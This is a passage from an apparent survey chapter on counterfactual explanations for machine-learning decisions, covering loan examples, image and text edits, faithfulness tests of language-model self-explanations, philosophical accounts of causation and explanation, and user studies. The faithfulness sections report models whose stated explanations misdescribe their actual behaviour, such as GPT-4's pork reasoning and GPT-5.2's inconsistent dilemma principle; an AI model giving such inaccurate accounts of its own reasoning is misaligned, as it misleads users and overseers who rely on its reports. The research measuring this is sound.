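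The difference also matters when the bank's data are wrong. For the applicant whose debts of £3,000 were recorded as £13,000, the closest counterfactual does not include debt. But correcting the debt alone would reverse the decision, so {debt} is a CXp and every AXp must contain debt. The only AXp here is {income, debt}. More generally, if correcting a set of wrong values would reverse a decision, every AXp contains at least one of the corrected features. An applicant given a complete and exact rule will therefore see at least one of the figures that need checking, whereas a single counterfactual may omit them all.

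## Counterfactual explanations for text, images and language models

A loan applicant can understand a change in income, but an image classifier's features are pixels, which mean almost nothing on their own. If every pixel of a 200-by-200 greyscale photograph becomes one level brighter on a scale from 0 to 255, the Manhattan distance between the two versions is 40,000, but nobody would see a difference. Turning 157 black pixels white gives about the same distance and can leave a visible white patch. A search for the closest photograph with a different label may therefore return one that looks identical to the original, as adversarial examples often do.

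Single letters are no better as units. Changing one letter turns "The film was not good" into "The film was now good", which reverses the meaning, while replacing "film" with "movie" changes several letters but barely affects the meaning. Deleting whole words, as Martens and Provost did with web pages, works less well for sentences. Deleting the last word of "The acting was terrible" leaves a fragment that no reviewer would write, and a classifier's output for that fragment may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary reviews.

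### Editing images with a generative model

One solution is to search only among realistic images. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. Latent-CF starts from the real image's code and adjusts the code, not the pixels, until the classifier gives the decoded image the desired label. Because the decoder learned from real images, a small change to the code tends to alter the shape of a digit or the expression on a face. Newer methods often use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, and guide those steps with the classifier's gradient.

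A counterfactual image made with a generative model depends on that model as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An edit that replaces only the snow with grass would reveal this. But if the generative model's training images nearly always showed wolves in snow, it may change the animal and the background together, and a viewer could not tell which change affected the classification. The viewer also has to spot the differences between the two images, whereas someone reading a counterfactual about a loan is told which feature changed.

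### Minimal edits to text

Language models can make similar edits to text. MiCE, a method from 2021, trains a language model to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To explain why a classifier called a review negative, MiCE blanks out the words that influenced the classifier most and fills the gaps with words that suit a positive review. It then runs the classifier on the result and varies the number of blanks to find the smallest edit that changes the classification. For example, "The acting was terrible" might become "The acting was superb".

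Polyjuice, also from 2021, rewrites sentences without using any particular classifier. Users can request a type of change, such as a negation, then run their own classifier on the variants and keep those that change its prediction. The same variants can be used with many classifiers, but there may be none that changes a given classifier's prediction. Neither method can guarantee that its edit is the smallest possible, because there are too many possible sentences to check.

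### Why one word rather than another

A language model writes text by choosing each word, or part of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates. The question of what would have changed its choice is too vague unless the questioner names a foil, meaning a specific alternative to compare with that choice. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had already used foils to explain text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. Their method keeps only the part of a classifier's internal representation that separates two chosen labels.

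Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to language models. In their example, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the most weight to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the important word was "dog", and when they compared "barking" with "walking", it was "stop".

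The simplest of their three methods removes one input word at a time. A word's contrastive score is

(fall in the model's output for the target) − (fall in the model's output for the foil)

Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Word removed | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| dog | 5 | 1 | 4 |

An ordinary attribution would rank "from" above "dog", but the contrastive score of "from" is zero because the word supports both verbs equally. The other two methods estimate such effects from gradients, which is faster for long texts because they do not have to rerun the model for every word.

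Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" and not "herself". For both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores generally picked out the grammatically relevant word better than the ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. With most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the relevant word and the word being predicted.

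They also asked people to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability, with or without an explanation. Contrastive explanations significantly improved the guesses. However, each explanation was for the same sentence participants were guessing about, so the study does not show that they could predict the model's behaviour on a new sentence. A contrastive attribution is also not a counterfactual, because it identifies "dog" as important but does not supply an input that would have made the model write "crying".

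### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A user can simply ask a language model what would have changed its answer. The model can reply in seconds without any search, but the reply is only a prediction about its own behaviour, and researchers can test it in three steps:

1. The model classifies a case.
2. It rewrites the case so that it would have given a different answer.
3. In a new conversation, the same model classifies the rewritten case.

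The new conversation prevents the model's earlier answer from influencing the later one. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied such tests to several forms of explanation and found that reliability varied by model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most reliable form for Llama 2, but lists of important words were more reliable for Mistral.

A counterfactual can be valid, meaning that it changes the model's answer, and still explain very little. If a refused loan applicant asks what would have led to approval, "an income of £60,000, no debt and ten years of credit history" is a correct answer, but it does not help locate the decision boundary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured both validity and how much larger the change to the case was than necessary.

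They could do this because they used very small datasets. The models predicted income from age and education, house prices from four features, and heart disease from another four. Each dataset contained every permitted combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, and the researchers ran each model on all of them, so they knew which case with a different answer was closest. They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. For the loan applicant, an income of £43,000 is 0.07 away and the perfect application above is 0.45 away, so the excess distance is 0.38.

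When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, the seven models usually gave valid ones that changed the input much more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 was asked to alter a house so that o3 itself would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house with the most rooms and floors 46% of the time.

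When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows how often each model found a closest valid counterfactual under this instruction.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% |
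| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

The most likely explanation for the failures is that the models did not predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never explicitly tried to do so, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers do not explain most of the failures, because when the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording. Difficulty with the distance measure cannot explain the best models' results either, since o3 always identified the closest of four given houses.

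*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), found a clearer benefit from model size. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model had to judge. With each doubling in size, the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer.

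The two studies are compatible. A model can reverse a film review by swapping "terrible" for "superb" without identifying exactly where its threshold lies. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text remained, not how far the edit was from the smallest one that would have worked. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

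When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and matched human judgements better, but they changed the models' answers less often. Readers would probably have found these explanations more convincing, although they were less accurate. Anyone who offers a counterfactual from a language model should therefore first run the model on the changed case to check that its answer changes. A program that can run the model repeatedly can also search for a smaller change.

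### Counterfactual simulatability

Language models usually explain their answers in ordinary prose rather than with counterfactual examples. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging these explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, or how well they let a person predict the model's answers to altered questions. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they cannot, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

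GPT-4 failed in this way when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues used language models to write altered questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers set aside the questions for which it implied none. They calculated two scores from the rest:

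- **Precision** is the share of questions on which the model gave the answer that people expected.
- **Generality** is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. An explanation about all birds has higher generality than one about eagles, because it applies to more varied questions.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. It also did not correlate with how factually correct and coherent people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate. However, the judgements were fairly subjective, and people often disagreed about what an explanation implied.

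A precision of 80% does not show how much the explanation helped, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation. Their measure is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors and scores 25%. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Each pair differed in at most two features, and five other language models made the predictions. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. They helped least with moral dilemmas and most with diabetes predictions.

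About 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, in one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

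A model's own explanations also removed slightly more errors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. This makes self-knowledge a weak reason to trust a model's explanation, though it does not rule out the small advantage in the earlier study, which used mostly larger models without this training.

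Karvonen and colleagues relied on experiments instead. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had misread a short computer program, stating that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9 when the correct range is 2 to 11. An AI agent varied the prompt and collected 30 answers to each version. Gemma made the mistake 26 times with the original parameter names, `max` and `min`, but only once with the neutral names `a` and `b`. The misleading names therefore caused most of the errors. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars, and its conclusion does not depend on the model's explanation of its own behavior.

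*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawback of using language models as predictors. The model under study was right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Yet predictors that saw no explanations or examples scored above 70% on several datasets, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the model. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. A high score may therefore reflect similarity between the two models rather than a useful explanation. Comparing scores with and without explanations guards against this, though it may underrate an explanation that the predictor ignores.

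People may also use explanations differently than language models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both. The human participants were told to predict how a "robot" would answer rather than give their own answer. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, the paper's results were also positive.

### Putting a computed counterfactual into prose

A conventional search program can also compute the counterfactual, with a language model used only to put it into words. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, used DiCE to compute counterfactuals for two small decision trees, one predicting income and the other survival on the *Titanic*. One small language model wrote three drafts of each explanation, and another merged them. Both had learned from explanations written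 by a model with 32 billion parameters.

To measure errors automatically, the researchers required each explanation to come with a list of the changed features, their old and new values, and the two predictions. A program compared each list with the true values and calculated the average share of features with correct values, the share of explanations with every value correct (shown in the table), and the share with both predictions correct.

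| System | Income | *Titanic* |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 86.5% | 59.0% |
| Small model, one draft | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| Small models, three drafts merged | 98.0% | 78.0% |

Even the merged explanations had at least one error in their lists for 22% of the *Titanic* cases. The measure checks only the list, so the prose beside it could still contain a different figure or a false reason. In one example, a draft attributed the changed prediction partly to age, which had not changed. The merging model identified this mistake, but its output also gave occupation as the main cause and claimed that marriage added financial stability. A counterfactual that changes several features at once does not show which of them mattered most, and the claim about financial stability is a guess about the world that does not come from the decision tree.

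Readers may not notice such additions. Fifteen people rated the merged explanations 4.4 out of 5 on average for overall clarity and coherence, the same as the large model's. The questions did not test whether the explanations were true of the classifier. Fluent wording also may not help people predict a model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) put feature attributions into words and found that sentences from a fixed template helped a language model predict another model's answers substantially more than fluent rewrites did.

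A template that inserts "£43,000" into a standard sentence avoids these errors for a short counterfactual such as the refused applicant's. A lender that prefers freer prose should check the figures in the finished text, not in a separate list, and remove any reason the search did not establish.

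## Why counterfactuals are expected to suit human understanding

A sentence such as "With an income of £43,000 you would have got the loan" is easy to read. Supporters of counterfactual explanations go further and claim that people already explain events to one another this way. They argue that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, want one or two causes rather than the full list, and readily imagine how things could have gone differently. They add that a counterfactual is useful even to people who know nothing about how the model works.

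### Why-questions and their foils

When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why Sutton was a robber at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) recounts how the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used this story to argue that an explanation depends on the alternatives under consideration. Bas van Fraassen developed a similar view, in which to ask why something is true is to ask why it is true in contrast to the other members of a set, called the contrast class.

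Germund Hesslow used contrasts to decide which causes are relevant. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, but nobody would offer oxygen as the explanation, because other barns contain oxygen and do not burn. Under Hesslow's test, a cause is relevant if it would have had the same effect in the comparison cases and if the effect would not have occurred without it in the actual case.

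The same test works for a loan. Suppose the refused applicant has a colleague with the same £30,000 income and the same £5,000 of debts, but nine years of credit history. The colleague scores 47 and gets the loan. The colleague would have been refused with only four years of credit history, and the applicant would have been approved with nine, so the short credit history passes the test. The low income fails, as the oxygen did, because the colleague has it too.

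*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and brought their ideas to a wide audience in computing. Its first major finding is that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they do not name the other event. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most researchers in these fields hold that all why-questions are contrastive in this way.

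Agreement among theorists does not show how often a system's users have a particular foil in mind. Miller also cites two studies of users. One found that "Why not?" questions were important in applications that respond to their surroundings, and the other found that users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly wanted information about contrasting cases. The first step of the argument is fairly safe for a refused loan, since most applicants will have approval in mind.

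### A few causes, not all of them

A foil also shortens the answer. Suppose an image classifier labels a bird as a crow. The bird's beak, feathers, wings and feet all contribute to the label, but someone who asks "Why a crow rather than a magpie?" already knows that it is a bird. Miller suggests pointing out what differs, such as the magpie's white colouring. The philosopher Peter Lipton noted that this lets the explainer answer fully without knowing every cause.

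Miller's second major finding is that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two and treat these as *the* explanation. Sparse counterfactuals fit this habit because they change few features. But people do not choose causes by numerical distance. According to Miller, cognitive biases influence the choice, and explainers adapt what they say to what they believe the listener already knows. A bank's program can adapt its explanations in this way only if someone supplies it with information about what the listener knows.

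The finding also describes what people accept, which may differ from what they need. An applicant may be satisfied with an explanation about income and never discover that the bank recorded the wrong debt. Much of the research is also about people explaining things to other people. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that it applies to machines too, because people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will expect the same kinds of explanation from them. That is plausible for a talking robot, but less obviously true of a letter from a bank.

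### Imagining that things had gone differently

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people imagine events turning out differently. In one of their stories, a man dies in a road accident on his way home from work. Some readers learned that he had taken an unusual route, and others that he had left work unusually early. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "If only", readers tended to change whichever detail was unusual.

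The psychologist Ruth Byrne has applied research on counterfactual thinking to AI. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, she argues that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show them how to achieve a better outcome. The abstract of *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, a talk at IPMU 2024, states that people often explain outcomes by imagining how things could have turned out differently, but that the explanations they prefer are not always the ones that help them predict an AI system's decisions.

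Children develop the ability to reason about how the past could have been different between the ages of five and twelve, according to research cited by Huang and Grote (2026) in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. This is good evidence that nearly every adult can follow the sentence about £43,000. Huang and Grote contrast counterfactuals with explanations that give summary statistics, which take more effort to understand. Researchers have to test whether people also draw the right conclusions from such a sentence, and Celar and Byrne (2023) noted in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* that few studies had done so.

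### Explaining without opening the model

For the fourth step, Wachter and colleagues point out that human working memory holds about seven items, while a modern neural network can have more than ten million parameters. They therefore doubt that anyone could meaningfully convey such a network's logic to a non-expert. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, and it can guide action because it includes a figure to aim for.

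Wachter and colleagues also give a philosophical reason for calling a counterfactual an explanation. In the theory of knowledge, a belief is "sensitive" when the person would not hold it if it were false. For example, someone who sees rain through the window would not believe it was raining if the weather were dry. In their adaptation of this condition, *q* explains a person's belief that *p* when the person would not believe *p* if *q* were false. In the loan case, the model takes the place of the believer, *p* is that the applicant is a bad risk, and *q* is that the applicant earns £30,000.

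White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, object that the original condition, which they attribute to Robert Nozick, was part of an analysis of knowledge. Wachter and colleagues do not argue for its use as a theory of explanation. This gap is real, but it does not defeat the case for counterfactual explanations, because James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, which White and d'Avila Garcez prefer, also requires answers to questions about what would have happened otherwise.

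### Lewis's closest possible world

Wachter and colleagues call the changed case the "closest possible world". The idea comes from philosophical work on counterfactuals, above all David Lewis's account of when a sentence of the form "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. If A is possible, the sentence is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. For example, "If I had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true if I was standing on a stone floor, because a world in which the glass falls and breaks is closer to the actual world than one in which there is also a mattress for it to land on.

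Lewis starts with a change and asks what would follow, whereas a program that computes counterfactuals starts with the result, here approval, and looks for the closest case that has it. Its search answers the question "If the bank had approved you, what would have been different about you?" The explanation is worded the other way round, as "If your income had been £43,000, the bank would have approved you." This rewording is legitimate only because the model does approve the application when the income is changed to £43,000.

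A world in Lewis's sense also contains everything, while the bank's changed case contains only three numbers. Lewis would let the applicant earn more through a "miracle", a small local breach of the laws of nature, after which the laws hold again. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method instead cuts the link between income and its usual causes, sets income to a new value and recalculates whatever depends on it. Wachter and colleagues consider their approach closer to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" than to Lewis's miracles, but they don't recalculate what depends on the changed value.

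If this applicant paid off £1,000 of debt for every extra £5,000 of income, an income of about £39,300 would be enough, because the debt would fall to about £3,100. The program gives £43,000 because it keeps the debt at £5,000. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly because accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. They add that treating features as independent suits people who are checking their data for mistakes, since an error in the debt figure need not affect the income figure. This second reason is convincing for those people, but it does not help someone planning for next year.

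Lewis's mature account judges the closeness of worlds by how well they preserve the actual laws of nature and matters of fact, while a program needs a distance formula, and its designers' choice of formula can change the answer. Lewis also denied that there must always be a closest world. Suppose the bank required a score *above* 45 and income could take any value. No approving case would be the closest, because for every sufficient income, a slightly lower one would also be enough. The bank would avoid this problem in practice because real incomes come in whole pennies.

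### A contrastive question and a counterfactual answer

Writers on AI often treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) uses "contrastive explanation" for answers to "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?" *Semantics and explanation* (2020) holds that counterfactual explanations embody Miller's principles of everyday explanation, especially the principle of contrast.

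Philosophers separate the two more carefully. Lewis explained a contrast by citing something in the actual history that would not have been part of the alternative. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him, and a trip to Oxford would presumably not have included that invitation in its history. Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding event from the actual history of what did not happen, so it needs no imagined history. "This bird has no white feathers" can therefore explain why the classifier chose "crow" over "magpie" without describing an altered bird.

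Dennis Temple doubted that contrastive questions are special, arguing that "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question. His argument seems to fit especially well when a lender has only two possible decisions, since "refused and not approved" is the same fact as "refused". Lipton replied that explaining both P and not-Q would require a full account of each, which is more than the questioner wants. On this view, the foil matters because it narrows down which causes to cite, even when it adds no new fact about the event.

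A counterfactual gives a contrastive answer if it leads to the outcome the person has in mind, but it may not answer the question if they are asking about a different foil. Miller distinguishes questions about a single case, such as "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", from questions that compare two real cases, such as "Why did you refuse me but approve my colleague?" The nearest counterfactual, that the bank would have approved the applicant with an income of £43,000, is true but does not answer the second question, since the applicant and the colleague both earn £30,000. Someone might also ask why the bank refused an application this year after approving one last year, or why it did not offer a smaller loan.

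Developers can fix much of this by letting people state their foil. The program can then aim for a smaller loan, or compare the applicant's file with last year's. It can't use the colleague's file, which is confidential, but a set of diverse counterfactuals might happen to include one about credit history. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Miller's survey supports this exchange because it describes explanation as part of a conversation. The objection therefore applies mainly to lenders that send a single counterfactual and take no further questions.

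### What people undo and what programs change

Kahneman and Tversky's readers changed what was unusual, and later research found that people also tend to undo events that somebody could have controlled. A search program instead makes whichever change gives the shortest distance. Suppose another applicant earns £38,000, has four years of credit history and normally owes £2,000, which would give a score of 46 and a loan. Last month the applicant's car broke down, the repair raised the debts to £5,000, and the score fell to 40. The applicant will probably think, "If only the car hadn't broken down." With Manhattan distance in standard deviations, the program changes income to £43,000, because that is a smaller change by this measure than paying off £2,500 of debt.

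Designers can bring a program's counterfactuals closer to the ones people imagine by giving changes to controllable features a smaller penalty. Unusual events are harder to take into account, because the bank's file contains the debt but not its history. A program also shouldn't always copy human habits, since the event that comes to mind most easily may have had little influence on the decision, and a counterfactual about something else could correct a false impression. But if the program changes features that people would not think of changing, its designers cannot cite the ease of everyday counterfactual thinking as evidence that users will find its explanations natural.

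### Statements about the model and about the world

A listener may also misunderstand what a counterfactual describes. Wachter and colleagues compare the counterfactuals from their diabetes model to the risk factors that doctors already discuss with patients, such as a body mass index above 40. This comparison is slightly risky because doctors base their warnings on evidence about the body, whereas a counterfactual about a woman's insulin level is based only on the model's behaviour. A patient could easily conclude that changing her insulin level would change her risk of diabetes.

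Wachter and colleagues accept that doctors choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model, but argue that simpler ones are still useful for other purposes. Their argument is more persuasive for loans than for medicine, because a loan applicant wants the bank's decision to change, and the model determines that decision. Wording such as "our system would have approved you" can also make clear that the statement concerns only the model.

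### Do counterfactuals identify what made the difference?

Philosophers also disagree about whether counterfactuals explain a decision. Many hold that people can at least partly explain an event by naming a difference maker, a factor without which it would not have happened. Under Woodward's more exact test for causes, one variable is a direct cause of another if some change to the first would change the second while all other variables stay fixed.

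By this test, the counterfactual about £43,000 identifies a real cause of the refusal, since changing income alone changes the decision. Credit history is also a cause, but the counterfactual omits it. Huang and Grote cite Baron (2023) for the conclusion that counterfactual explanations can capture difference makers under certain conditions. The example suggests a limit to that defence, since a valid counterfactual gives true but not necessarily complete information about causes.

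Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises two doubts. The first is that complex or secret systems may not reliably provide difference makers. Anyone with access to a model can check its counterfactuals, so this doubt has limited force against them unless the owner denies outsiders access.

The second doubt is that naming a difference maker is often not enough. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The lender may use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second policy is arguably less fair, but the counterfactual "With a longer loan history you would have been approved" is the same under both. Taylor accepts that this statement can help someone who only wants to succeed next time. But the applicant needs the lender's reasons to judge whether the decision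 was fair, and Taylor doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for reasons. The people who chose the features may have had reasons, but searching the model will not reveal them.

White and d'Avila Garcez argue that counterfactuals explain little even about the model. In their example, a bank refuses Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have approved him at $35,000. This doesn't show whether $35,000 is a strict threshold, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had enrolled on an MBA course. Following Woodward, they say an explanation needs both an approximately true equation relating the features to the output and counterfactuals that the equation supports. They add that physicists would not accept a list of counterfactuals in place of the governing equations.

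A general law is not enough to explain an outcome. If every man who takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John takes them, then John will not become pregnant, but the pills make no difference. White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, provides both an equation and counterfactuals. In one case, a network gave a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised the probability to 57%, while CLEAR's equation predicted 61%. Users can judge from this gap of four percentage points how far to trust the equation.

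For the invented bank, the equation would be more informative, since an applicant could use it to work out the effect of any change. But equations for real models may contain interactions and exponents. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that a data scientist may want the full equation, while a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most. Their argument shows that a counterfactual is a partial explanation, but it doesn't show that a customer should be given a different one.

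Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that customers can make good use of algorithmic explanations. According to Huang and Grote's summary of their argument, interpreting such explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject, which lenders cannot assume the public has. Huang and Grote reply that counterfactuals are less exposed to this criticism because they are intuitive. But being intuitive only makes a counterfactual easy to understand, and customers may still be unable to interpret it. A customer who is told "With an income of £43,000 you would have got the loan" may understand the statement without knowing whether the bank's use of income was justified.

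## What experiments with people have found

Researchers have given people counterfactuals, feature weights, rules or no explanation, and compared what they said and did to test whether they drew the right conclusions. People often like counterfactuals, and in some experiments they predicted a system's decisions slightly better with counterfactuals than with no explanation. However, the experiments do not show that counterfactuals are easier to understand than weights or rules.

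Studies of "understanding" measure at least four different outcomes, and an explanation that does well on one may do badly on another.

| Outcome | How researchers could test it at the invented bank |
|---|---|
| Preference | Applicants choose which explanation they would rather receive |
| Felt understanding | Applicants rate how well they understand the bank's decisions |
| Accuracy in predicting the system | Applicants say whether the bank would approve other people |
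| Quality of the joint decision | Loan officers decide with the model's help, and researchers count how many borrowers repay |

Developers have not tested most counterfactual methods with people. Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanation in 2021. According to *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), only 21% of those papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties of the method they proposed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives 7% as the share with any user evaluation, but this probably confuses the two figures. User testing is also rare in the rest of explainable AI, according to a more recent paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

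### Counterfactuals and feature weights

Röber and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare counterfactuals directly with feature weights. They recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model, and split them into four groups. One group saw only the model's price. Each of the other three also saw one type of explanation, either SHAP values, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature. For the refused loan applicant, an interval counterfactual might be "With an income of £45,000 to £50,000, debts of £4,000 to £6,000 and four years of credit history, you would have got the loan." Even the worst combination in those ranges scores 45, which is enough for the loan.

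The experiment had three parts. In the first, participants saw the model's price and their group's explanation for 20 houses, and estimated what each house was really worth. In the second, they saw only the features of 20 more houses, and estimated both the true price and the model's price. In the third, they decided for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. Better estimates gave them a better chance of winning a gift card.

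In the first part, people with SHAP values made errors about 0.10 standard deviations smaller than those of people with no explanation. The improvement was 0.12 with single counterfactuals and 0.16 with intervals, but only the improvement with intervals was statistically significant. In the second part, no group predicted the model's prices significantly better than another. In the third part, people with intervals chose the model significantly more often than people without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

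Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, yet they conclude that interval explanations are clearly superior. They also treat the first part as a test of understanding, but participants could see the model's price during that part and could have reduced their errors by staying close to it. The second part is a better test of whether people had learned how the model works, and the explanations made no measurable difference there.

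An older experiment gave feature weights a slight advantage. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the answers of two classifiers, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They made one round of predictions without explanations, studied the explanations, and then predicted the same cases again. These cases were new in some tests and edited versions of the explained cases in others. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that each classifier got about half of them wrong, which kept students from doing well just by working out the correct answer.

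Before seeing the explanations, the students correctly predicted 70.7% of the income classifier's answers and 62.7% of the film classifier's. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to their accuracy.

| Explanation | Income | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (a series of edits that ends in a counterfactual) | +5.3 | −1.9 |
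| Prototype (a similar typical case) | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain of 11.3 points was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the results by type of test, the only significant gain was 9.5 points for prototypes, on edited cases. They reported 20 comparisons, and chance could easily produce one such result. The margins of error were also wide. The true effect of the decision-boundary explanations on the income data could plausibly be anything from a 5-point loss to a 15-point gain, so the experiment cannot show that they are worse than LIME. It also doesn't show that they are better than rules, since their gain on the income data was almost identical to Anchors'.

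Poor quality may also have made the counterfactuals less useful. One review called a film "simple in form but rich with human events", and the program changed this to "simple in link but unique with human events". A student would struggle to learn anything general from that change. Better counterfactuals might have produced a better result, but so might better versions of the other methods.

The students also rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. These ratings did not reliably predict whether the students would get the next answer right. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings, yet they barely improved predictions about income.

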